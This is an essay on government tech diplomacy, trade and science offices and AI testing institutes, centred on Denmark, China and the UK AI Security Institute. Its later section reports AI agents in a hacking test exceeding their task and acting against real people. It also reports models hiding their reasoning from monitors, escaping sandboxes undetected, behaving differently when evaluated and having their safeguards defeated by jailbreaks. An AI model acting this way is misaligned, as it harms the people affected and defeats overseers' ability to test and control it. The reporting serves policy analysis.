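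None of the targets mentions AI by name. Ittelson and Rauchbauer counted terms in the digital foreign policies of six countries and found only one reference to artificial intelligence in the 2021 Danish strategy behind the targets, which is about 4,000 words long. Switzerland's 2020 strategy had 53 in about 23,000 words, roughly nine times as many for its length.

This counts against the claim that a resident diplomat hears things early. By early 2021, Danish diplomats had been in Palo Alto for more than three years, and ChatGPT was less than two years away. They had paid some attention to AI, since *The TechPlomacy Approach*, the office's original rationale, gives AI's effect on jobs as its first example. A published strategy also reflects what ministers want to say in public, and the diplomats may have written much more about AI in confidential cables. If those cables contained a warning,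 though, it had little visible effect on Denmark's priorities.

### What companies and diplomats said about each other

The fullest evidence from people other than the Danes is Ittelson and Rauchbauer's 2023 study, which combined 37 interviews with extensive desk research. The diplomats and the company staff agreed that tech diplomacy was crucial to understanding between governments and companies, which is not very surprising because everyone in the sample worked in tech diplomacy. The study does not give the number of interviewees from each side. It is good evidence of how the work is done and what annoys people about it, but it cannot show how much a post adds because it has no comparison with governments that had no post in the region.

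Companies valued Denmark's single point of contact, while investors saw diplomats as a way to reach talented people and young companies in other countries.

The companies also complained that diplomats often failed to see how policy affects technology and investment. They cited the growth of American companies selling privacy tools after the EU passed its data protection law. They said some local diplomats had little say in their capitals and could not reach the officials who mattered, while others seemed to have come to promote their government's policy rather than discuss it. Employees have less reason to share information with a diplomat they believe cannot influence anything at home, so a weak connection to the ministry probably harms an outpost's reporting as well as its influence.

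The diplomats struggled to find the right person inside a company to talk to about AI or quantum computing. Company structures were hard to understand and could change without notice. Some diplomats asked contacts in the US government, their embassy in Washington or their ministry at home to help them reach someone in the Bay Area. This undermines the idea that living nearby is enough, because if a diplomat has to go through Washington to reach someone at a nearby company, the embassy in Washington could have made the contact itself.

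Ittelson and Rauchbauer drew a similar conclusion. They wrote that a regional presence mattered less after the pandemic, because companies allowed remote work and governments were appointing ambassadors with global mandates, but they still considered it essential to understand what was happening on the ground.

The study's age matters more than usual here. The interviews took place when the technology industry was cutting staff, and much of the discussion concerned social media platforms, which had years of practice dealing with governments. OpenAI appears in the study as one of several influential companies outside the largest group. Frontier AI developers have since become among the companies governments most want to reach, but nobody seems to have done similar interviews with their staff.

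### The companies that did not want an embassy

Soon after the 2021 strategy came out, researchers at the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) made the most direct criticism of the Danish model in *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*. They argued that the original analysis had missed that the companies did not want diplomatic relations. Denmark's diplomats therefore had poor access to the companies' leaders, which damaged the whole project. They also argued that the aims were far too broad for a small foreign service, and that Denmark might have an interest in how technology companies behaved but mostly lacked the influence to change it.

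The researchers advised Denmark to stop trying to change companies by talking to their leaders, and to concentrate on one subject, the inequalities that technology makes worse, through the EU, the UN and existing foreign ministry programmes. They also disliked Denmark's mix of political criticism and export promotion, which gave the companies two different messages.

DIIS did not say how many meetings the companies had refused, but Klynge had already confirmed that access was a problem. Eight months into the post, he told the Mountain View Voice, for *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice*, that some companies had been "very, very difficult to get access to". He had begun by "playing nice" and had since become more critical in public. He singled out Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as accessible. Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington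 State, more than 1,000 kilometres north of Klynge's office, but it also has its own digital diplomacy department, so its interest in dealing with governments mattered more than its distance from Palo Alto.

Klynge still thought the post was necessary. He argued that nobody would question the need for an embassy to the United States, and that the same should be true of an industry that might have more influence than many countries. He admitted that the post was a foreign policy experiment and that people at home were impatient for results.

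Klynge had given most of his answer by the time DIIS published its criticism. Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020) argued in *Diplomacy in the Digital Age* that fast technical change and the influence of multinational companies had left diplomatic services with a "diplomatic deficit". On this view, the companies' reluctance was part of the problem the post existed to solve. They acknowledged some "hard-won lessons" and proposed new coalitions of governments, institutions and the industry. A company that risks little by ignoring Denmark would find 20 governments harder to ignore.

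Later Danish strategies relied increasingly on this idea. *Denmark to get new tech ambassador*, in The Copenhagen Post, reports that the foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, called for a new strategy when Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard succeeded Klynge in 2020. The resulting strategy emphasised work with like-minded countries, the EU and NATO, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021). The 2024 strategy went further, stating that tech diplomacy cannot be reduced to one embassy or office.

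Coalitions also make sense legally. Jovan Kurbalija, who contributed to Ittelson and Rauchbauer's study, pointed out in a news report carried by Nordot that Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with the companies, because that is the EU's responsibility. Denmark can influence those rules only by persuading its European partners.

Denmark's foreign ministry says the country led the creation of the EU's digital diplomacy, with the backing of all 27 member states, and that this led to the EU office in San Francisco. It also credits Danish efforts with directing NATO's attention to new technology, and counts more than 200 partners in Tech for Democracy, a Danish initiative that brought together governments, companies and civil society. The government gave the Danish parliament much the same list. Denmark was active in these efforts, but 26 other countries also had a say in EU policy, and the EU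 office attributes its opening to a commitment made at a 2021 summit between the EU and the United States.

Even if Denmark deserves all the credit, these results answer only part of the criticism. They show that a small country can get larger organisations to take up its concerns, which is a good reply to the charge that Denmark has too little influence. But they do not show why its diplomats need to be in California, since Danish officials can persuade other EU members in Brussels, where NATO also has its headquarters. DIIS had also wanted Denmark to narrow its aims, and the coalition strategy did not do that. The 2024 strategy has 12 priorities, from quantum technology to cyber diplomacy.

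Denmark itself seems to have accepted part of this. In August 2023 it moved the ambassador from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen and left the Californian team in place. Engtoft Meldgaard said in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* that the dialogue with the major companies was mature enough for her staff to handle the daily work, though she would still visit regularly. The foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, linked the move to the growing importance of technology in EU politics.

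The new arrangement is easier to defend than the original one. An ambassador's rank is most useful where governments bargain with each other, which for Denmark usually means Brussels. Following an industry is mostly a job for less senior people who talk to their counterparts every week. DIIS's point about access also matters less for that job. A diplomat who wants a company to change its policy may need to see the chief executive, but one who wants to know what the company is planning can often learn enough from a policy manager or a researcher. These arguments support having two or three good advisers in Palo Alto, which is much more modest than an embassy to the technology industry.

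### Dealing with AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 strategy gave AI more attention than the previous one had. The Danish foreign ministry promised to recruit an AI specialist, raise Danish priorities with the leading AI companies, and use its Silicon Valley staff to collect the latest knowledge for Danish authorities. The ministry now puts AI governance first in its list of daily topics. Its work is harder to document than its promises because it has not published a list of the AI companies its diplomats meet or of what they learned from them.

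In August 2026 the Danish team also lost its best-known member, Engtoft Meldgaard, who left after six years to become commercial director of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum company (Computerworld, *Hun har en vigtig besked til alle danske CIO'er*, 2026). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's organisation chart from that month shows Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head of the department for tech diplomacy. A single point of contact works well while the same person stays in the post, but a successor has to earn the companies' trust again. The staff in Palo Alto already know the companies and can help with this, which is another argument for keeping them there.

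The EU office has been active, but AI has usually come up as part of another topic. Its cybersecurity event in March 2026 covered AI along with quantum technology and digital identity. In April the European commissioner Michael McGrath discussed plans to clarify how EU data protection law applies to AI. The January event on digital markets had speakers from the review site Yelp and the technology blog Techdirt. The office's summaries of these events do not name anyone from a frontier AI developer. De Graaf and his colleagues may well meet those companies in private, and private meetings are more likely than public ones to produce something worth reporting to Brussels.

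When a US order restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, European governments suddenly needed to know a great deal about one AI company, Anthropic. Five days after Anthropic announced the order, the EU and the United States were discussing a special arrangement that would let Europeans use the most advanced American models, according to Computerworld's *Efter forbud mod Mythos 5 og Fable 5* (2026). Neither San Francisco post is publicly known to have warned its capital in advance. A resident diplomat could have asked Anthropic which customers the order affected and when the company expected to restore service. But Anthropic could not lift the order, so the EU had to negotiate with the US government.

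The order also weakened Denmark's original comparison between companies and states. Klynge and Samuelsen had seen companies that rivalled states in power, but one of the most important of them had to obey a single government department. Computerworld's *Det kommer USA's pludselige forbud mod udlændinges brug af AI-model til at betyde* (2026) reports that Jan Damsgaard, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thought the order had destroyed an illusion. He argued that Europeans had treated AI as a product they could buy, when it was a geopolitical asset that belonged to someone else. An adviser in Palo Alto can still tell Copenhagen what the companies are building, but will also have to work closely with the embassy in Washington to find out whether Danes will be allowed to use it.

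## The case for trade and science offices

A diplomat who asks an AI company for a meeting usually wants something from it, such as an explanation or a change of policy. Trade officers and science attachés more often have something to offer, such as an introduction to a customer, an investor or a university laboratory. People who want an introduction will explain their plans in some detail to get one. Supporters of these offices think a government learns most about technology this way, as a by-product of useful work.

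Trade and science work is also the older kind of tech diplomacy. Ittelson and Rauchbauer cite Patricia Gruver, co-founder of the Tech Diplomacy Network, who calls it "diplomacy for tech": attachés help companies, universities and start-ups in different countries to work together. By 2023 diplomats' conversations with Bay Area companies had moved from economic and innovation questions towards democracy, human rights and security. On the by-product view, diplomats learn less as a result, because companies send policy staff to talk about human rights, whereas possible customers meet the people who build and sell the product.

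### What people tell someone who can help them

Danish officials who do this work describe it as an exchange. For *Virkningsevaluering af Innovation Centre Denmarks aktiviteter*, Stage, Bloch and Falkenberg (2023) interviewed eight current and former managers and attachés from Denmark's innovation centres in Silicon Valley, Munich, Tel Aviv and Bangalore. The interviewees agreed that their activities had to benefit the local side as well as the Danes. One in Bangalore said the staff could not keep turning up without delivering anything. The staff also used insight from local contacts into particular fields to write information material.

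An officer can learn a lot from what people ask for. A start-up that wants a research partner is probably still working out whether its idea is feasible, while one that wants a distributor has a product to sell. Founders who are raising money have to say how much they want and what they will spend it on. The officer also learns about hiring when a company asks how to bring an engineer over from the officer's country, or a professor complains that half a research group has left for industry. One request means little, but an officer who handles 50 in a year may notice that robotics companies, say, have stopped asking about research grants and started asking about factories.

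The staff do not have to be experts to do this. An interviewee in Silicon Valley told Stage and colleagues that the centre would never have deep expertise in every field it covered, and its job was to make the right matches. An officer without technical training may still struggle to judge whether a product works, and founders looking for money are unlikely to tell them if it doesn't.

### China's science and technology diplomats

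China has the most closely documented network of this kind. In 2021 its Ministry of Science and Technology employed more than 140 science and technology diplomats in embassies and consulates. It also published a monthly bulletin of the "international technological cooperation opportunities" they had found. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers every entry from 2015 to 2020. The entries describe 642 projects from 335 companies, universities, institutes and individuals in 37 countries.

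The diplomats' work began with a form on which the ministry asked Chinese companies and research institutes to describe technology they lacked. It asked whether they wanted a mature product, something close to production or a laboratory result, how long they would need it, and whether they would rather buy know-how, do joint research or send staff abroad for training. On other forms, an organisation could ask for specialists to recruit, or invite a diplomat home to speak about the latest science in the host country. The ministry kept the answers in databases and shared them with its diplomats.

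The diplomats then looked for foreign partners who could fill the gaps. They worked with Chinese professional and student associations, and with the United Front, a network of organisations through which the Communist Party builds influence abroad. They also held matchmaking events where Chinese investors could negotiate with foreign companies. The consulate in Houston helped run a series of these events from 2017 to 2019, drawing about 300 American businesses a year.

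A 2018 report from Houston shows how much a company will tell someone who may bring it money. A policy adviser would struggle to get half as much detail from an interview. Carmell Therapeutics, a biotechnology company in Pittsburgh, wanted $20 million. The report describes the company's patented material for healing bones and wounds, the results of its second round of clinical trials, the planned start of the third and when it expected approval from the American regulator. It also gives Carmell's terms for a joint venture in China, including who would own the intellectual property there.

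Most of the projects matched China's published industrial plans. About a quarter concerned medicines and medical devices, 17% information technology and 12% advanced materials. Fedasiuk and colleagues also found terms related to AI in 171 of the 642 entries, or 27%, but they searched for words as broad as "automatic", "unmanned" and "prediction". An automatic floor-cleaning machine listed in the bulletin may well have been counted. The sorting by industry was also uncertain, since two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 entries and agreed on 67.

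The study's evidence that the system worked is weaker than its evidence of how it worked. The researchers picked 30 companies at random from the 2015 and 2016 entries and searched for later links with China. Fourteen had formed a partnership or otherwise exposed their technology, eight had not, and the public record was too thin to judge the other eight. The test was generous, as the 14 included a South Korean electronics company that had attended a conference in Chengdu and a British sensor company whose former software developer had taken an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. In at least three cases the link came before the diplomats' report, and in one of these a Chinese firm had bought a Norwegian company five days earlier.

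Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the diplomats had caused the reversed cases or were building on existing relationships. They had no comparison group of similar companies that the diplomats never mentioned. They also could not check systematically whether university and state laboratories had shared anything, because these laboratories, unlike companies, seldom announce deals. They advise readers to treat the list as a sign of what China wanted rather than what it could get.

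Nearly everything in the bulletin is open reporting and matchmaking. A company that offers a licence to a Chinese buyer has not been robbed, even if its own government would have preferred another buyer. The press has sometimes confused this activity with theft. Kim's *Chinese Diplomat Called a Broker Stealing Technology* did so when presenting the CSET findings to Korean readers, and its headline misidentified CSET, a university research centre, as the US government. CSET's later summary, *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem* (Daniels, 2023), describes the diplomats as working in addition to China's "illicit practices", not as part of them.

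Some of the surrounding conduct is harder to defend. In 2017 a Communist Party body in Hunan province paid at least $178,000 towards research projects in nine countries and sent the money through Chinese universities, which hid its source. The ministry also asked on its form whether the other country restricted exports of the technology. The study does not show what the diplomats did when exports were restricted. Espionage is a separate matter, with different evidence and laws.

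China is probably less unusual than Fedasiuk and colleagues argue in using diplomats and state information-gathering to serve private companies. Australia's landing pad and Japan's trade organisation also help private companies at public expense. China stands out more for how systematically it asked people at home what they needed before sending anyone to look for it.

China now has more to offer than it did in the years the study covers. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, describes it as a leading funder and host of science and technology projects, particularly in the Global South. But governments with something valuable to trade may decide to withhold it. The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reports that China's progress in several strategic sectors may lead it to restrict the outflow of its critical technologies. Its diplomats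 would then have less to exchange in the fields foreigners most want to discuss with them.

### What the official evaluations measured

European governments have paid for several evaluations of their own networks, and the results are nearly always favourable. Oxford Research's *Evaluation of the Danish Innovation Centres* (2015) was the first to assess all six of Denmark's centres together. It judged their "additionality" to be high, meaning that they achieved things that would not have happened otherwise, because they had made good use of partnerships with Danish clusters and with governments, universities, start-ups and investors abroad. These partnerships show that the centres were busy and well connected, but not what Danish companies would have managed alone.

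The same consultancy, Oxford Research, evaluated Swissnex, the Swiss science network, for the State Secretariat that runs it. The *Evaluation of the swissnex Network* (2020) combined an online survey of Swiss users with interviews and visits to all five offices. Among respondents, 81% were satisfied with the services they received, and 74% agreed that Swissnex could give them access to a relevant local network. Results that took more effort were less common. Among start-ups and other innovative companies, 24% had developed a new product, service or commercial activity, and 17% had made sales in the country. Among individual researchers, 16% had produced or were preparing a joint publication or funding application.

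In the same survey, 65% of users in the start-up and business growth programmes said they knew more about the local research and innovation scene as a result, and 39% of academic users said they had a better knowledge of the research agenda. These figures support the idea that useful work produces knowledge, at least for the people the office helps, but they don't measure how much of that knowledge reached officials in Bern.

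Oxford Research was less encouraging about "trendspotting", the activity closest to tracking. It found that Swissnex kept up with the latest trends through its contacts with leading local researchers and companies, but advised the network to rethink its trendspotting and outsource it to "the frontrunners". A supporter of the by-product view could accept both points. Staff who work with a robotics laboratory on an exhibition will hear where robotics is going, and may hear less if they set out to write a trend report.

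The Swiss Federal Audit Office was more sceptical about evaluations of this type. In an earlier audit, it noted that user surveys in 2010 and 2015 had been positive, while the government had only partly carried out the recommendations of a 2006 external evaluation. It also found that the Swiss had mostly chosen office locations case by case, as opportunities arose. User satisfaction is a poor test of a location, because a researcher who enjoyed a visit to one city cannot tell whether an office elsewhere would have been more useful.

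There is less evidence from Britain. The UK Science and Innovation Network (2024) publishes "impact stories" about its own successes, including its help with a £3 million joint funding call with Japan for research on AI and society. There seems to be no public external evaluation of the network.

Stage and colleagues are the most candid about these problems in their 2023 study of the Danish centres. They could not interview anyone who used the centres, and they shared the transcripts with the two ministries in charge, a fact some interviewees mentioned as they answered. They also explain that success is hard to measure because an office that helps others to innovate has only an indirect effect. Evaluators therefore often count something easier, such as the number of companies the office has contacted, and staff tend to neglect work that nobody counts. Some employees at the Danish centres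 also have income targets, which give them a reason to spend a morning with a paying client instead of explaining a new AI model to a ministry.

### Consulates and exports

Economists have studied trade more rigorously, because governments record exports every month. In the best-known early study, published in 2007, the Berkeley economist Andrew Rose compared exports from 22 countries to about 200 destinations and found that they were roughly 6% to 10% higher for each additional consulate. Rose assumed that cheap communication had already taken away much of embassies' information-gathering role, and that foreign ministries had therefore begun to present themselves as export promoters.

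Other economists studied the question before and after Rose. In *Does Economic Diplomacy Work?*, Moons and van Bergeijk (2016) pooled 32 studies from 1986 to 2011 and found that every form of economic diplomacy except state visits had a positive effect on trade and investment. An earlier version of their analysis, *A meta-analysis of economic diplomacy and its effect on international economic flows*, found clearer effects for embassies than for consulates or export promotion offices. This difference matters in San Francisco, where nearly every post is a consulate or an export promotion office.

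Comparing countries at a single moment can mislead, because governments open offices where trade is already growing. The exports may have led to the consulate. Later researchers have therefore looked at what happens when an office opens or closes. Turkey opened 39 embassies in eight years, and *Impact of the Presence of Embassies on Trade* estimates that an embassy raised Turkish exports to its host country by 30%. Most of the gain came from differentiated goods, which vary by maker, so buyers need to know more about the seller. A study of 28 African countries, *(Exploring) the Impact of Turkey's Embassies on Trade with sub-Saharan Africa*, puts the increase at 108%. Turkey's business councils in Africa also had a positive effect, and if they arrived at about the same time as the embassies, it would be hard to separate the two effects.

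*Sizing Up the Impact of Embassies on Exports* deals with part of this problem by using firms from Norway, a similar country, as a control group when Swedish embassies opened and closed. Large and medium-sized Swedish firms responded most strongly, so the study gives somewhat weaker support to offices that concentrate on start-ups.

Ahmed and Slaski (2022), in *Ambassadors as CEOs*, studied the months when American embassies had no ambassador, using data on trade with around 170 countries from 1963 to 2014. Each month of a vacancy cut total trade by about 2.5%, almost entirely through lower American exports. To check that falling trade was not causing the vacancies, they used the turnover that follows a new president's inauguration, which has little to do with conditions in any one host country, and the result held. The effect varied greatly with the host's income. Exports to Burundi fell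 by 10.5% for each month without an ambassador, and the drop was much smaller in rich countries such as France and Germany. Ahmed and Slaski think diplomats help most where officials are more likely to delay shipments or invent new rules. If so, foreign trade offices in California would probably have modest results.

All of these studies measure trade rather than knowledge. A consulate can help sell a lot of machinery without anyone there learning what an AI laboratory is building, and an attaché's excellent warning may not affect exports at all. The finding about differentiated goods suggests that embassies help companies learn about each other, but it does not show that their governments learn anything. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing how soon ministries with and without a post heard about the same development.

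### Companies that do not need an introduction

Offices whose main work is making introductions mostly meet people who want to be introduced. This is a serious problem for following frontier AI, because only a few companies do the leading work and investors already compete to fund them. OpenAI, for example, does not need a consulate's help to find investors. The companies that do ask for help may be the ones that local investors have turned down, so an officer who judges the field by them could get a distorted picture of it.

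The Chinese bulletin fits this objection well. Of its 77 American projects, 69 came from the consulate in Houston, two each from Chicago and New York, and four from posts the entries did not identify. None can be traced to San Francisco, although China has a consulate there. Senstone, a Ukrainian start-up seeking $2 million for a wearable device that transcribed speech, had moved to Redwood City, a short drive from the San Francisco consulate, yet even it appeared in a report from Houston. The other AI examples Fedasiuk and colleagues describe are a Belgian supplier of chip-making equipment and an Israeli maker of sensors for self-driving vehicles. All three companies could interest a manufacturer, but Beijing would have learned very little from them about the large language models OpenAI was developing in the same years.

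China's San Francisco staff may have covered AI in reports the ministry did not publish, so the bulletin does not prove that they missed it. Its entries show that a government collecting partnership opportunities finds mostly young firms, universities and public laboratories that want money, buyers or collaborators.

Supporters of trade offices can reply that most of what a ministry needs to know about AI is available outside the laboratories. Start-ups that build on the leading models quickly learn which tasks the models do reliably and which still need human checking. They also know what the models cost to run and when customers start cancelling older software. A health minister deciding whether to buy an AI system for hospitals may learn more from three companies that have sold one than from a conversation with Anthropic's policy team.

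Frontier laboratories also need things that governments and their companies can provide, including office space, electricity for data centres, large public customers and skilled staff with permission to work in the country. When OpenAI and Anthropic expanded in London, somebody had to discuss buildings and hiring with them. An investment officer in that position can learn how many people a laboratory plans to hire, and for what work, well before it advertises the jobs. But the officer is also trying to win the investment, so has little reason to report anything home that might put ministers off.

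On balance, the reply holds for information about how AI is spreading through the economy and how the laboratories are expanding abroad. It does not hold for the results of tests on unreleased models, which a company has no need to show to someone who is helping it find an office. A government that already pays for a trade or science post could learn more from it by copying the more routine half of the Chinese system, which is to ask its own departments what they want to know. An officer with ten questions from the health and energy ministries can raise them in meetings that would have taken place anyway.

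## The case for technical testers

An investment officer who helps an AI company find a London office will probably not learn what the company's next model can do. The company's own staff may not fully know either, because developers discover many of a model's abilities by giving it tasks after training. Even an engineer who answers a diplomat's questions honestly can only pass on what the company has already tested. Supporters of technical testing conclude that a government needs staff who can run their own tests.

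Britain has invested heavily in technical staff. In June 2023 its science department had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), and less than a year later AISI had more than 30. In *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, a recruitment page, AISI argues that responsible action on AI requires technical expertise "in the heart of government".

In April 2024, AISI tested models already on the market and found that even basic "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safety rules, could defeat their safeguards. Without such technical expertise, a minister could have heard a company's policy manager describe those safeguards accurately and still believed that they worked.

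### From agreement to report

Testing before release starts with the developer's agreement. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to work with governments on safety evaluations.

The developer then has to give the testers access. AISI tests models before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Any government can test a model with an ordinary account once it is on sale, but only the developer can provide it before then. The developer may also supply a version without safeguards, which is better for measuring ability because a model that refuses a dangerous task may still be capable of it.

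In 2024 AISI's tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and how well a model could act on its own. In a hacking test, testers may give an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) the same internet access an attacker would have and see how far it gets. AISI also wrote Inspect, a program for running such tests, and made it free for anyone to use.

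A score means little by itself, so testers compare it with earlier models' scores and with human performance. One common measure is how long a human expert would need to do the hardest tasks that a model completes reliably. Officials can follow that figure from one model to the next without understanding hacking.

AISI shares its findings with the developer, which can use them to strengthen the model's safeguards, and publishes some of its results. It also works closely with other government experts, including those at the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies.

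These tests carry risks that a consulate does not have to manage. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had gone beyond their task and used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. About a month later, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI, but a small country that copied AISI's methods might not have a similar agency to call on.

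### What AISI has found

The finding on hacking is the easiest to use in planning. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well above that trend. If the length keeps doubling every five months, the tasks will be about five times longer in a year and 28 times longer in two. The trend may not last two years, but an official planning a two-year security programme would be unwise to base it on what models can do today.

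Another result helps governments estimate how long they have to prepare. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after release. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model shows a worrying new hacking skill, a ministry can therefore expect a freely available model to match it within about half a year. The estimate rests on few models and covers only cyber skills, so it may not apply to other fields such as biology.

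A health or interior minister would need to know that AI safeguards have improved but can still be bypassed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, which the government described as a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried, and several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

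Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, describes several ways in which this monitoring is becoming less reliable. AISI had predicted the general direction in May, but the technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the changes came faster than AISI had expected.

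One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model in the tests had managed problems that would take such a student six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot check steps the model does not write down.

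In another test, the researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in less than 15%.

A minister who saw only the 45% figure could easily misread it. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all its runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape, assuming it refused about equally often in every sandbox. The researchers had also asked it to escape, and they were testing a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

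Officials could have learned part of this without testers, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had themselves reported that their latest models were harder to monitor. AISI added a comparison of competing companies' models on the same tests, which no single developer had much reason to publish. The public results leave out who developed one of the models, code-named DERWENT, which escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts. A foreign ministry can learn from that figure that the problem is not confined to one model, but it will not know which company to contact.

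### How the findings reached the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. The next day he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs, and his office published it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that it was highly uncertain, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

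Few other outposts or institutes can show such a direct effect on a head of government. Within a day of receiving the letter, Burnham used it to support four principles for controlling AI, which he plans to take to the G20 group of large economies when Britain leads it in 2027.

However, Burnham told the committee that his announcement had also come from conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, including Anthropic. Some people in the companies had told him that governments needed to intervene. The testers supplied evidence about how the models were changing, but a test could not have revealed that company staff were worried too. This is a reason to employ testers, but it gives little support to the idea that they can replace diplomats.

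### What the testers do not see

A test shows what a particular model can do when prompted, but not what the company will train next, how much computing power it has set aside for that, or when it expects to finish. A company can also keep a model for its own use and never offer it for testing.

The largest gap may be how companies use models internally. In his evidence to the committee, Burnham quoted AISI's view that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written a paper with senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, believe companies often use models internally without safeguards. If so, a model could do a great deal of work inside a company before any government tester saw it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice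 for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

Another problem is that a model may recognise a test, and one that behaves better under observation will get a better score than it deserves. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. AISI found that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them. Testers can try to make their tasks look more like ordinary work, but that becomes harder as models improve.

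Testers may also learn things they cannot pass on. Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and security details, but a ministry that relies on a foreign evaluator's public reports will get only what the company allows the evaluator to publish.

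### What a San Francisco office would have added

In 2024 the British government planned a San Francisco branch to help AISI with recruitment, contact with the AI laboratories and relations with the United States. A research director was to lead its first technical staff, according to Fowle (2024) in *UK Government opens AI Safety Institute in San Francisco*. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* adds that the government hoped to share research and test models with the Americans.

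The branch probably never opened, so AISI's record gives some idea of what a testing institute can do without one. AISI recruited well enough, more than tripling its technical staff to over 100. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. At least seven of the eight jobs listed on *Current openings at AI Security Institute* are in London. An American branch might still have attracted good researchers who did not want to move to London, but nobody has published a count of the people AISI lost for that reason.

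AISI also stayed in contact with the laboratories despite the distance. A tester can send tasks to a model over a network from London as easily as from San Francisco. AISI was lucky to have Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic nearby, and it recently signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. An institute in Ottawa or Canberra has fewer developers nearby, so it might gain more from a Californian branch than AISI would have.

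Britain's relationship with the United States depended mostly on formal agreements. A month before Britain announced the branch, the two governments agreed that their institutes would share information and exchange expert staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. British testers could therefore work beside American ones without a British office in California.

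A branch might still have been useful. Testers who live near a company's engineers might hear about a flaw in a test sooner, or learn how the staff use an unreleased model. A consulate could gather some of this information if its diplomats knew what to ask. Without the branch, AISI still did most of what it had planned, and that is the only comparison available. A government with money for only a few testers should therefore probably base them near its own ministers, who can ask them follow-up questions, and pay for their flights to California.

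### Testing institutes in other countries

Ten other countries have set up bodies similar to AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. These bodies differ a good deal in size, and few have a legal right to see a model.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. AISI's £66 million a year is more than ten times as much. Japan's institute, which opened in February 2024, is part of a government agency for information technology. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Recent counts of technical staff are hard to find for all three. A count would also be hard to interpret, because institutes like these also write guidelines and testing standards and do academic research, so their technical staff are not necessarily testing frontier models.

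Canada, Japan and Singapore do not appear to have the legal power to make a foreign developer hand over a model before release. Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the law sets no penalty for refusing.

The EU AI Office is the main exception. Under the AI Act, the office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's information is inadequate or the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The European Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026. They mostly cover models that companies offer in the EU, so the EU has little power over a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. The AI Office is also a regulator, with lawyers and policy staff as well as engineers. AISI has a weaker right of access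 but much more practice at testing models before release.

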